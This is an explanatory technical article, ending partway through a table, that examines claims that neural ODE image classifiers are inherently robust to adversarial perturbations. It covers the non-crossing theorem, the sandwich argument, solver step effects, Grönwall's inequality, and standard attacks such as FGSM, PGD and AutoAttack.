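# Non-crossing trajectories and time-invariance as arguments for neural ODE robustness

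## Neural ODE classifiers and adversarial inputs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural-network layer that transforms its input by evolving it under a differential equation for a fixed time. Researchers have used these layers in time-series models, generative models and image classifiers. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change that a person would hardly notice. Yan, Du and colleagues argued in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) that neural ODEs resist such changes better than ordinary convolutional networks, and that a basic property of differential equations explains why. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020.

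### From residual blocks to a differential equation

Many image classifiers are residual networks, or ResNets: stacks of blocks, each of which adds a correction to whatever enters it. If z is the list of numbers entering a block and f is the small network inside, the block's output is z + f(z). Now put a step size h in front of the correction and let each block advance a clock by h:

z(t + h) = z(t) + h · f(z(t), t)

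An ordinary residual block has h = 1. Subtracting z(t) from both sides and dividing by h gives

(z(t + h) − z(t)) / h = f(z(t), t)

To cover a total time T with N blocks, set h = T/N. As N grows and h shrinks towards zero, the left side becomes a derivative, and the stack of blocks turns into

dz/dt = f(z, t)

The layer's input is the starting state z(0), and its output is z(T), the equation's solution at time T. Each block of a residual network usually has its own weights, whereas a neural ODE uses one network f throughout and gives it the time t as an extra input.

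Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, turned this limit into a trainable layer and named it the neural ODE. Others had already interpreted residual networks as approximate solutions of differential equations. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, trace that idea to work by Haber and Ruthotto in 2017. Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks in a small classifier of handwritten digits with one neural ODE. The resulting network had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the residual network. Neural ODEs are still often tested on image classification, and *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026) cites eight works that did this.

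In a one-dimensional neural ODE with f(z) = 0.5z and T = 1, the function f is the *dynamics*. It gives the velocity of the state at each point and time, so a state at z = 2 moves at speed 1. A *trajectory* is the path from one starting point. The trajectory from z(0) = 2 is 2e^(0.5t), which reaches 2.57 at t = 0.5 and 3.30 at t = 1. The *flow map* sends every starting point to its end point at time T. Here it multiplies by about 1.65, taking 2 to 3.30 and 3 to 4.95. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, treat the flow map's output as the features the layer has learned.

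The *Lipschitz constant* of a function, L, is the smallest number such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between their inputs. The dynamics in the example give velocities of 1 and 1.5 at the points 2 and 3, a difference of 0.5 for inputs one unit apart. The ratio is the same for every other pair, so L = 0.5. The flow map has its own Lipschitz constant, 1.65, and only this one directly limits how far apart two outputs of the ODE can be. Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, z² changes by 21 between 10 and 11 and by 201 between 100 and 101, and the change per unit keeps growing without limit as z increases. For states with many coordinates, the definition uses distance (usually Euclidean) in place of the plain difference.

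Lipschitz dynamics also guarantee that the layer is well defined. By Picard's theorem, a starting point has exactly one trajectory if f is continuous in t and has a finite Lipschitz constant in z that holds for all t. Chen and colleagues note that a network with finite weights and standard activations such as tanh or ReLU meets this condition, and Yan and colleagues assume it.

### How a computer solves the equation

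The equation can almost never be solved on paper for a trained f, so software approximates the trajectory in steps. Euler's method, the simplest, evaluates f at the current state, adds h times that value to the state, and repeats. In the example above, one Euler step of size 1 takes 2 to 3, the same result a residual block would compute. Ten steps of size 0.1 reach 3.26, much closer to the true 3.30. Yan and colleagues also used steps of 0.1, with T = 1, so their neural ODE is in practice ten small residual steps that share weights.

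Adaptive solvers choose the step size as they go. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a popular one, DOPRI5, does this. At each step, DOPRI5 computes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and uses their difference to estimate the error. If the error is within the user's tolerance, the solver accepts the step and tries a new step size, often a longer one. Otherwise, it retries with a shorter step. A looser tolerance saves computation but follows the true trajectory less closely. Because the step sizes depend on the input, the solver can take slightly different sequences of steps for two nearly identical images.

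### The three parts of an ODENet

The state of a neural ODE keeps the same number of coordinates from start to finish, so the layer cannot by itself turn thousands of pixels into ten class scores. Yan and colleagues therefore placed it in the middle of a classifier that they call an ODENet:

image → feature extractor → neural ODE → linear classifier → class scores

In the version for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the feature extractor uses two convolutional layers to turn the image into a map with 64 channels. The neural ODE, whose dynamics consist of two more convolutional layers, transforms that map. The final part averages each channel over the image and combines the averages into ten scores. The whole network has about 140,000 parameters. The convolutional network used for comparison has the same first and last parts but uses ordinary residual processing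 instead of the neural ODE.

Batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, makes the processing of each image depend on the other images in its batch. Yan and colleagues used group normalisation instead, so that each image's dynamics are independent of the others, as the non-crossing argument requires.

An attacker changes the image x by δ, which moves the neural ODE's starting point from g(x) to g(x + δ), where g is the feature extractor. The distance between these points is at most the Lipschitz constant of g times the size of δ. If that constant were 5, an image perturbation of length 0.5 could move the starting point by up to 2.5. Even a neural ODE that never separated nearby states would start with this displacement. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and rely on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, to restrain the extractor, but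 weight decay only discourages a large Lipschitz constant and does not bound it.

Robustness also depends on the last part of the network, which assigns the label. The label changes only when the end state crosses a boundary between classes, so a displacement that changes the label of an image close to a boundary may not change the label of one farther away.

Some later work leaves the extractor out of the definition of an attack. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) defines an attack as a bounded change to the neural ODE's starting point. Such results apply directly to the flow map, but they cover an ODENet only if there is also a limit on how much the extractor can amplify a change to the image.

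### Adversarial examples and attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that lies close to a correctly classified one but that the classifier gets wrong. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured as a distance from the original input. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example as a valid image within distance ε of the original whose highest class score belongs to a wrong class.

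The distance is usually either the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a max-norm limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) is common for colour photographs, while experiments on MNIST often allow 0.3. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a max norm of 0.3 and a Euclidean norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

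The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest of the standard attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, which tells them for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it makes the classifier worse. They then move every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

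x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the loss and y is the correct label. They explain that this works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.05. Moving each pixel by 0.1, a tenth of its range, in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. On MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 made one of their multi-layer networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

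Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the permitted region around the original, PGD projects it back to the nearest permitted point. Attackers often start from a random point inside the region and run the procedure several times. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, used 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image.

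Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can find attacks much weaker than the worst case, because its step size is fixed and the usual loss can stop giving useful directions.

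Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved forms of PGD that set their own step sizes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries modifications and checks how the scores change, without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this field. Yan and colleagues tested their networks before AutoAttack existed, using random noise, FGSM and PGD.

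All these tests report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack of a stated size. Papers differ in which images they count, and Yan and colleagues counted only those that the network had labeled correctly before the attack. If a network labels 80% of unperturbed images correctly, a score of 50% by their method corresponds to 40% of the whole test set.

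### Gradient masking

Robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Gradient-based attacks search poorly when the gradient is zero, wrong or too noisy to follow, a condition called *gradient masking*. In an extreme case, a classifier first rounds its input coarsely, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. FGSM then has no direction to follow, but a small perturbation that crosses a rounding threshold may still change the label.

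Rounding can also mask gradients. When a network assigns its chosen class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein studied a published model with this problem. Dividing all its scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its decisions, and PGD then found adversarial examples that it had missed.

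In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The causes of masking they list include numerical instability and repeatedly feeding a network's output back into it, which a neural ODE solver does by design. Huang and colleagues argue that adaptive step sizes can also disturb the gradient enough to make PGD fail.

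Signs of masking include random search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a one-step attack outperforming a many-step one, and a larger budget failing to raise the attacker's success rate. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing once the budget is large enough. Passing these checks is reassuring but not conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can show none of the usual symptoms and still owe its apparent robustness to masking.

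### The two arguments

Yan and colleagues argued for the robustness of neural ODEs in two ways, in addition to reporting test scores. Their first argument is that trajectories of a neural ODE never cross, so the trajectory of a slightly perturbed input is confined by its neighbours and ends close to where the original ends. Their second argument, time-invariance, concerns TisODE, a variant whose dynamics do not depend on time. They argue that an input displaced along the original trajectory follows the same path but reaches each point earlier, and that a training penalty on movement after time T keeps the two end states close together.

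## Why trajectories cannot cross, and the argument from this to robustness

The non-crossing argument rests on a textbook theorem about differential equations that applies to almost any neural ODE people train. The argument then concludes that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, and this step is doubtful.

### The theorem and its proof

Yan and colleagues use the theorem in the following form. Suppose that the dynamics meet the conditions of Picard's theorem: they are continuous in t and have a finite Lipschitz constant in z. Let z₁ and z₂ be two solutions of dz/dt = f(z, t) with different starting points. Then

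z₁(t) ≠ z₂(t) for every t ≥ 0

The proof, which Dupont and colleagues include in an appendix, runs time backwards. Suppose the two trajectories did meet, at a point p and a time t*. Let s = t* − t be the time remaining until the meeting, and write w(s) for the state at that moment. As s increases, the state retraces its path, and it obeys

dw/ds = −f(w, t* − s)

The minus sign does not change how much the velocities at two points differ, so the reversed dynamics have the same Lipschitz constant as the original ones. They are still continuous in time, so Picard's theorem applies to them too. Exactly one reversed trajectory therefore leaves p, and it is in exactly one place at s = t*, which is time 0 on the original clock. But z₁ and z₂ both pass through p at time t*, and they started in different places. This is a contradiction, so the trajectories cannot have met.

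Without the Lipschitz condition, trajectories can merge. An example is dz/dt = −2√z for z ≥ 0. A state that starts at 1 follows (1 − t)², reaches 0 at t = 1 and stays there, together with a state that has been at 0 all along. A state at 0 at t = 1 therefore has more than one possible past. The Lipschitz condition fails because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. The velocities at 0 and 0.0001 differ by 200 times the distance between the two points, and for 0 and 0.00000001 the ratio is 20,000.

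Ordinary network layers do not have this problem, so *LyaNet* (2022) treats the assumption as mild. The corner in a ReLU is not a problem, because the theorem does not require f to be differentiable. Yan and colleagues' dynamics also include group normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation. This step is still Lipschitz because standard implementations add a small constant before dividing, although L can then be large.

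The theorem needs L to be finite, but its conclusion is the same for L = 0.1 and L = 1,000.

It also concerns only states that are at the same point *at the same time*. For example, if dz/dt = 1 − 2t, the velocity depends only on time, and the trajectory from z(0) is z(0) + t − t². A state that starts at 0 rises to 0.25 at t = 0.5, then falls, passing 0.16 at t = 0.8. Another state that starts at 0.16 is moving up from that same point at t = 0. The two trajectories pass through 0.16 in opposite directions, but the states are 0.16 apart at every moment, so their curves never touch on a graph of state against time.

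The dynamics of an ordinary ODENet depend on t, so its trajectories may pass through the same point at different times and leave in different directions. This is impossible with time-invariant dynamics, because the velocity at a point does not change over time. Two states that pass through the point at different times therefore follow the same path from there on.

### What the theorem implies for the flow map

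Because trajectories never meet, two different inputs never give the same output, so the flow map is one-to-one. Its inverse recovers the input by integrating backwards from T to 0, as *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) points out. Grönwall's inequality implies that the flow map and its inverse are both continuous, which makes the flow map a *homeomorphism*. It can bend, stretch and squeeze the space of states, but it cannot tear the space or glue separate parts together.

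In one dimension, non-crossing means that the flow map preserves order. Dupont and colleagues show that no neural ODE with a one-dimensional state can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The difference between the two states would have to change continuously from 2 to −2, so at some moment it would be zero and the trajectories would meet. When they trained a neural ODE on this task, it sent all inputs to roughly 0, which makes the squared error about as low as it can be without the trajectories crossing.

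In the plane, their main example has two nested classes. One class fills a disc of radius r₁ and the other fills a ring around it, between radii r₂ and r₃, with a gap in between. A linear classifier after the neural ODE can separate the classes only if a straight line divides their end states. Dupont and colleagues prove that no flow map can achieve this:

1. Take the disc of radius r₂. Its edge belongs to the outer class, and the whole inner class lies inside it.
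2. A homeomorphism sends the edge of this disc to the edge of the disc's image and the interior to the interior.
3. Draw a straight line through any interior point of the image. The line leaves the image in both directions, so the interior point lies between two edge points.
4. A linear score at a point between two others lies between their scores. If every edge point scores above the threshold for the outer class, every interior point does too, including those of the inner class.

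The same proof works in any higher dimension, with a ball inside a shell.

A training set, however, contains separate points rather than a solid ring. Dupont and colleagues trained neural ODEs on 1,000 points from the inner region and 2,000 from the outer. In two dimensions, the network eventually fitted the data by pushing the inner points against the ring, stretching it, and finally forcing them through gaps between the sampled outer points. As this happened, the solver needed more and more steps, and the network handled new points poorly. A neural ODE can thus approximate a classification that it cannot represent exactly, but the flow becomes badly distorted.

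They fixed this by adding coordinates that start at zero. With a third coordinate, the flow can lift the inner disc out of the plane and above the ring, and a flat surface can then separate the classes. On images, adding channels raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also observe that convolutions placed before a neural ODE have a similar effect when they increase the number of channels. Yan and colleagues' extractor turns one grey channel into 64, so the limit on separating nested classes probably restricts an ODENet very little. Only the neural ODE in the middle of the network is invertible. The extractor before it may map two different images to the same state, and the classifier after it maps many states to the same label.

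Invertibility is also in tension with the claim of robustness. An ideally robust layer would send a picture and its slightly altered copy to the same end state, but a neural ODE can only shrink the difference between them, enormously perhaps, but never to zero. Robustness requires the distance between the two outputs to stay below some limit, and the theorem guarantees only that this distance is above zero. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* links adversarial vulnerability to high local sensitivity of the map from input to output, and an invertible map can be arbitrarily sensitive.

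### When the solver breaks the property

The theorem describes exact solutions, but a trained network runs on a solver's approximation. One Euler step sends z to z + h · f(z, t). Suppose that two different states a and b landed on the same point. Then

a − b = −h · (f(a, t) − f(b, t))

The right side has length at most hL times the distance between a and b. If hL is below 1, this is shorter than the left side, which is impossible. So an Euler step is one-to-one whenever hL < 1. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) proved the equivalent result for residual networks in *Invertible Residual Networks*, showing that a block z + g(z) is invertible if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. To invert such a block, one starts from its output y and repeatedly replaces the current guess x with y − g(x). According to *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators*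 (2025), 10 to 20 repetitions usually give a small error.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For dz/dt = 20z and h = 0.1, hL is 2, yet each step multiplies the state by 3, which is one-to-one. Trouble arises when the dynamics pull states inwards too fast for the step size. For dz/dt = −kz and h = 0.1, each step multiplies the state by 1 − 0.1k:

| Dynamics | hL | Factor per Euler step | Factor after ten steps | Exact factor at T = 1 |
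|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0067 |
| −10z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000045 |
| −20z | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.000000002 |
| −25z | 2.5 | −1.5 | 57.7 | 0.00000000001 |

With −10z, every state lands on 0 after one step, so the starting state can't be recovered. With −20z, the state that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1, and the one that starts at 2 alternates between 2 and −2. Their order flips at every step, and the straight lines joining successive positions cross at 0. After ten steps both states are back where they began, although the exact solution would have brought them almost to 0. With −25z, the computed trajectories diverge even though the exact ones converge.

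Yan and colleagues chose a step size of 0.1 to balance computation against the continuity of the flow. At that step size, the guarantee requires L below 10. They gave no value for L and wrote that bounding it directly is very difficult. Their networks may have satisfied this condition, or may have had non-crossing trajectories without satisfying it, but they did not establish either.

Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, examined trajectories in trained networks. In one task, a neural ODE predicted which of three valleys a rolling particle would come to rest in, given its initial position and velocity. Its trajectories were smooth and did not cross when it was trained with Euler steps of 1/256, but they crossed with steps of 1/8. The dynamics in these experiments were time-invariant, so distinct paths should not have crossed even at different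 times.

They then replaced the solver after training. If a network represents a differential equation, a more accurate solver should give the same predictions. Networks trained with small steps passed this test. Those trained with large steps lost much of their accuracy because their weights had adapted to the solver's errors, which made them in effect ordinary residual networks. The minimum number of steps needed to pass depended on the data. With Euler's method, it was between 9 and 16 for MNIST and between 17 and 33 for CIFAR-10.

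Yan and colleagues' ten steps would fall within the range for MNIST and below the range for CIFAR-10, on which they also ran a test. The comparison is rough, because Ott and colleagues put no feature extractor before the neural ODE, so it had to do more of the processing itself. But good accuracy does not show that a network takes enough steps to keep its computed trajectories from crossing, since accuracy showed no clear dependence on step size when Ott and colleagues trained and tested with the same solver. Before crediting a network's robustness to non-crossing, one would have to check that its computed trajectories do not cross, for example by testing it with a different solver from the one used in training.

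### The sandwich argument

Yan and colleagues explain the link to robustness with a state that has a single coordinate. Let z₁(0) be the feature that the extractor computes from some image. Pick two neighbouring starting points, z₂(0) on one side and z₃(0) on the other, and let ε be smaller than the distance to either of them. An attacker who moves the starting point by less than ε leaves it between z₂(0) and z₃(0). Call the perturbed trajectory z̃₁. It cannot cross either neighbour, so it is still between them at time T, and so is the original. The distance between the original and perturbed end states is therefore at most the gap between the neighbours' end states:

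|z̃₁(T) − z₁(T)| ≤ |z₃(T) − z₂(T)|

A convolutional network, they continue, has no such bound. They conclude that ODENets are "intrinsically robust" because of the non-crossing property.

The inequality is true for exact solutions with one coordinate, but z₂ and z₃ are also slightly perturbed versions of the original input. The inequality therefore limits the effect of one perturbation by the effects of two others, which the theorem does not limit. If z₂ and z₃ end far apart, the bound is useless.

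The dynamics dz/dt = 5z show how this can happen. They have L = 5, so the theorem applies and no trajectories cross. Every trajectory is its starting point times e^(5t), which by T = 1 is a factor of about 148:

| Trajectory | Start | End at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower neighbour | 0.90 | 133.6 |
| Original | 1.00 | 148.4 |
| Perturbed | 1.05 | 155.8 |
| Upper neighbour | 1.10 | 163.3 |

The perturbed trajectory stays between its neighbours throughout, as the argument requires. But the perturbation has grown from 0.05 to 7.4, and the bound is 29.7. If the classifier separates two classes at 150, the perturbation changes the label. The ratio of the final distance between two states to their initial distance is the *expansion factor*. Here it is 148, and replacing the 5 with a larger number can make it arbitrarily large without making trajectories cross.

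The sandwich holds because a one-dimensional flow map is increasing, and it holds for any increasing function, however steep. For example, tanh(1000z) rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as z goes from −0.001 to 0.001, and it still sends every point between two neighbours to a value between theirs. Neural ODEs can produce steep functions too. Li, Lin and Shen (2019), in *Deep Learning via Dynamical Systems*, proved that flow maps can approximate any continuous increasing function on a bounded interval as closely as desired. Their result allows the network's weights to change over time and sets no limit on the integration time, but it holds even when the dynamics are given by a small ReLU network.

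The contrast with convolutional networks is also weaker than Yan and colleagues suggest. A convolutional network with finite weights is a chain of Lipschitz functions too, so a small change to its input changes its output by at most a constant multiple of that change. The constant may be very large, but so may the gap between z₂(T) and z₃(T). In one dimension, a residual block z + g(z) is increasing whenever g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so it has the sandwich property without being a neural ODE.

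Such blocks can also stretch distances considerably. Behrmann and colleagues show that a block whose correction has Lipschitz constant c can increase distances by a factor of up to 1 + c. With c = 0.9, ten invertible blocks could increase a distance by a factor of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* gives the example of doubling an input, which no single such block can do but two in a row can, if each multiplies by √2.

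One version of the sandwich argument does work on a line. If the network places both neighbours in the same class, and that class corresponds to a single interval of end states, then every input between them must end in that interval and receive the same label, however much the flow stretches distances. This guarantee requires correctly classified neighbours on both sides of the input, and it applies only on a line, where an input has just two sides.

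### More than one dimension

In a plane, two neighbouring trajectories cannot confine another between them, because it can go round them. For example, if the whole plane rotates by half a turn between t = 0 and t = 1, the state at (−1, 0) moves to (1, 0) and the state at (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0). The two states swap places, which is impossible on a line, while staying a distance of 2 apart.

The inequality itself also fails. Consider a state with coordinates x and y and the dynamics

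dx/dt = 5x, dy/dt = −5y

which stretch the plane in one direction and squeeze it in the other. Let the original input be (0, 0), which stays where it is, and choose neighbours at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). By T = 1 the squeezing has brought the neighbours to within 0.0013 of each other, with the original between them. Now perturb the original to (0.05, 0). This starting point is closer to the original than either neighbour is, but it ends at about (7.4, 0). The sandwich argument would have limited the deviation to 0.0013.

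Confining a trajectory in the plane requires a whole ring of starting points around it. A homeomorphism sends the inside of a ring to the inside of the ring's image, so a state that starts inside the ring stays inside its image. This properly generalises the one-dimensional picture, but it has the same weakness. In the example above, a ring of radius 0.1 around the origin becomes an ellipse about 30 units long and little more than 0.001 wide. A perturbed state that starts inside the ring stays inside the ellipse, but it may still end up almost 15 units from the original. Showing that the ring's image is small would require already knowing that no perturbation of that size grows much.

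The guarantee from correctly classified neighbours does not carry over in practice either. In Yan and colleagues' MNIST network, the state of the neural ODE has roughly 10,000 coordinates, and a surface that encloses a point in that space has only one dimension fewer. MNIST's 60,000 training images give isolated points, which do not form a closed surface. Even in two dimensions, in Dupont and colleagues' experiment with the nested classes, the flow carried points of one class out through the gaps between the training points of the other.

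Li and colleagues proved that, in two or more dimensions, a flow map followed by a simple output layer can approximate any continuous function, provided the error is averaged over a bounded region. This does not contradict the nested-circles proof, because the approximation may be badly wrong in a channel through the ring that is thin enough to hardly affect the average. The functions it can approximate include ones that vary extremely fast, so the non-crossing property cannot by itself set any limit on how sensitive a neural ODE classifier is.

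The networks Yan and colleagues trained may still have been robust, since a trained flow may happen to keep nearby inputs together. Their tests suggested that ODENets resisted perturbations better than the convolutional networks used for comparison. But something other than non-crossing would have to explain this resistance, because trajectories also don't cross under dynamics that multiply every perturbation by 148.

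### How later work received the argument

In 2021, Kang, Song and colleagues raised the central objection in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, which is that non-intersecting trajectories do not guarantee that a small perturbation of the starting point leads to a small perturbation of the output at time T. Their example is the identity map, which satisfies the non-crossing property but passes on every perturbation at full size. Their method trains the network so that features lie near equilibria, which are points where the dynamics are zero, and so that these equilibria draw nearby states back towards them.

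Researchers still used the original argument in 2022. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), repeated it unchanged. In *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs*, Pandey, Chasmai and colleagues (2022) used neural ODEs to outline organs in medical scans from only a few labelled examples. They state that, because trajectories do not cross, perturbations of the input "lead to small changes in the output", whereas the output of a convolutional network is unpredictable.

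Pandey and colleagues' explanation is close to the version with correctly classified neighbours. Training brings features of the same class together, so a perturbed feature that starts among them should remain among them. This would hold if the features had one coordinate, but they have many. They also added Gaussian noise to the features during training and used two extra penalties to keep noisy and clean versions close together. Either measure could improve robustness in a network whose trajectories cross, so the success of their full method is weak evidence for the non-crossing explanation. They also mention gradient masking by adaptive solvers as a rival explanation.

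De Marinis and colleagues summarised the sandwich argument in their 2025 literature review, again as a bound that residual networks lack and that makes neural ODEs intrinsically more robust. Their own analysis takes a different route. It starts from the inequality

‖x₁(T) − x₂(T)‖ ≤ C · ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖

and treats the size of C as decisive: if C is much larger than 1, small perturbations may grow significantly. They add that ordinary training does not generally keep the growth moderate, and they propose changing the weights to achieve this. If non-crossing were enough to make a neural ODE robust, there would be no need for such a correction.

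Yan and colleagues came close to the same view in their original paper. When they introduce TisODE, they write that the key to improving robustness is to control the difference between neighbouring trajectories, and they cite Grönwall's inequality, which bounds this difference.

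## Grönwall's bound on how far nearby inputs can separate

Grönwall's inequality limits the expansion factor of a neural ODE in terms of the Lipschitz constant L of its dynamics and the integration time T. Thomas Grönwall published it in 1919. Yan and colleagues state it in their appendix, following Howard's lecture notes *The Gronwall Inequality* (1998), and give only an upper limit on the distance between two end states. The same reasoning also gives a lower limit, which is the one that corresponds to non-crossing trajectories.

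### Deriving the two limits

Take two trajectories z₁ and z₂ of the same neural ODE, and let r(t) be the distance between them at time t.

1. The distance cannot change faster than the two states move relative to each other. Their relative velocity is f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t), so |dr/dt| is at most the length of that vector.
2. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, that length is at most L · r. Therefore −L · r ≤ dr/dt ≤ L · r.
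3. For the upper limit, multiply r by e^(−Lt). The derivative of the product is e^(−Lt) · (dr/dt − L · r), which step 2 makes zero or negative. The product therefore never increases, and e^(−LT) · r(T) ≤ r(0).
4. For the lower limit, multiply r by e^(Lt) instead. The derivative is now e^(Lt) · (dr/dt + L · r), which is zero or positive. This product never decreases, and e^(LT) · r(T) ≥ r(0).

Rearranging both results gives

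e^(−LT) · r(0) ≤ r(T) ≤ e^(LT) · r(0)

With L = 2 and T = 1, for example, the expansion factor lies between 0.135 and 7.39, so two states that start 0.1 apart end between 0.0135 and 0.739 apart.

The derivation does not assume that the trajectories stay apart. The distance r between them can have a corner where it reaches zero, so dr/dt might not exist there. In a new version of *The Gronwall Inequality*, Howard (2025) shows that the derivative exists at almost every moment, which is enough for steps 3 and 4.

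*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) derives the lower limit by running time backwards, as in the proof that trajectories cannot cross. Reversing time leaves L unchanged, so the inverse of the flow map also can't expand a distance by more than e^(LT). If the inverse expands distances by at most a factor of 148, the forward map can't shrink them by more than that factor.

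### Non-crossing is the lower limit

If two inputs differ, r(0) is positive. The lower bound then implies that r(T) is also positive, which is the non-crossing property, and gives the minimum distance between the trajectories at time T.

Guaranteeing robustness requires an upper bound on how far nearby inputs can separate. *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) uses a condition based on K, the Lipschitz constant of the whole classifier, from image to class scores, under the Euclidean norm. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least √2 · ε · K, no perturbation of length up to ε changes the label.

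In an ODENet, K is at most the product of the constants of the extractor, the flow map and the linear classifier. Suppose these are 5, e^(LT) and 1, and ε is 0.5. With LT = 1, a lead of 9.6 in the scores is enough to guarantee the label. With LT = 5, the required lead is 525. The sandwich argument starts from Grönwall's lower limit on the expansion factor, which is not used in this calculation and does not help guarantee the label.

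### Only the product of L and T matters

Over time T, the dynamics dz/dt = Lz multiply every distance by exactly e^(LT), and dz/dt = −Lz by exactly e^(−LT). Both have Lipschitz constant L, because the constant measures only how much velocities differ, not whether the difference drives states apart or together. L and T alone therefore cannot give a tighter version of either limit.

Most dynamics reach neither limit. The half-turn of the plane described earlier requires L = π, so Grönwall's limits are 0.043 and 23.1 times the initial distance, but the rotation leaves every distance unchanged. Distinguishing expansion, contraction and rotation requires a quantity that keeps the sign of the growth, such as the logarithmic norm.

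The limits move apart quickly as LT grows:

| LT | Smallest possible expansion factor | Largest possible expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,026 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 485,165,195 |

Yan and colleagues set T = 1, as most implementations do. This looks like a safeguard against exponential growth over time, but it isn't one. Take dynamics f with L = 1 and let them run until T = 10. Now speed everything up tenfold, with a new clock s that runs from 0 to 1:

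dz/ds = 10 · f(z, 10s)

Every state follows the same path as before and ends at the same point. The integration time is now 1, but the Lipschitz constant is 10, so LT has not changed. Since training determines f, it can also set this speed, for instance by enlarging the weights of the last layer in f.

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Chu, Wei and Zhao, 2020) uses much longer integration times, T = 100 for MNIST and T = 500 for CIFAR-10. Even if L were only 0.1, LT would be 10 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, and the bound for CIFAR-10 would allow an expansion factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

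### A flow that expands some distances and shrinks others

A large upper limit permits exponential divergence without proving that any two states diverge. The one-dimensional dynamics

dz/dt = z − z³

illustrate the difference. They have equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. A state between 0 and 1 moves up towards 1, and a state between −1 and 0 moves down towards −1.

The slope of the dynamics is 1 − 3z², which is 1 at z = 0 and −2 at z = ±1. The largest slope in absolute value between −1 and 1 is therefore 2, so L = 2 on that interval. Over the whole line there is no finite L, but Grönwall's inequality needs a constant only for a region that contains both trajectories, and states that start in this interval stay there. The exact solution is

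z(t) = z(0) · e^t / √(1 + z(0)² · (e^(2t) − 1))

The inputs in each of two pairs are 0.02 apart. The first pair, −0.01 and 0.01, lies on either side of 0, and the second is 0.80 and 0.82.

| T | Grönwall's upper limit | Expansion factor, −0.01 and 0.01 | Expansion factor, 0.80 and 0.82 | Grönwall's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
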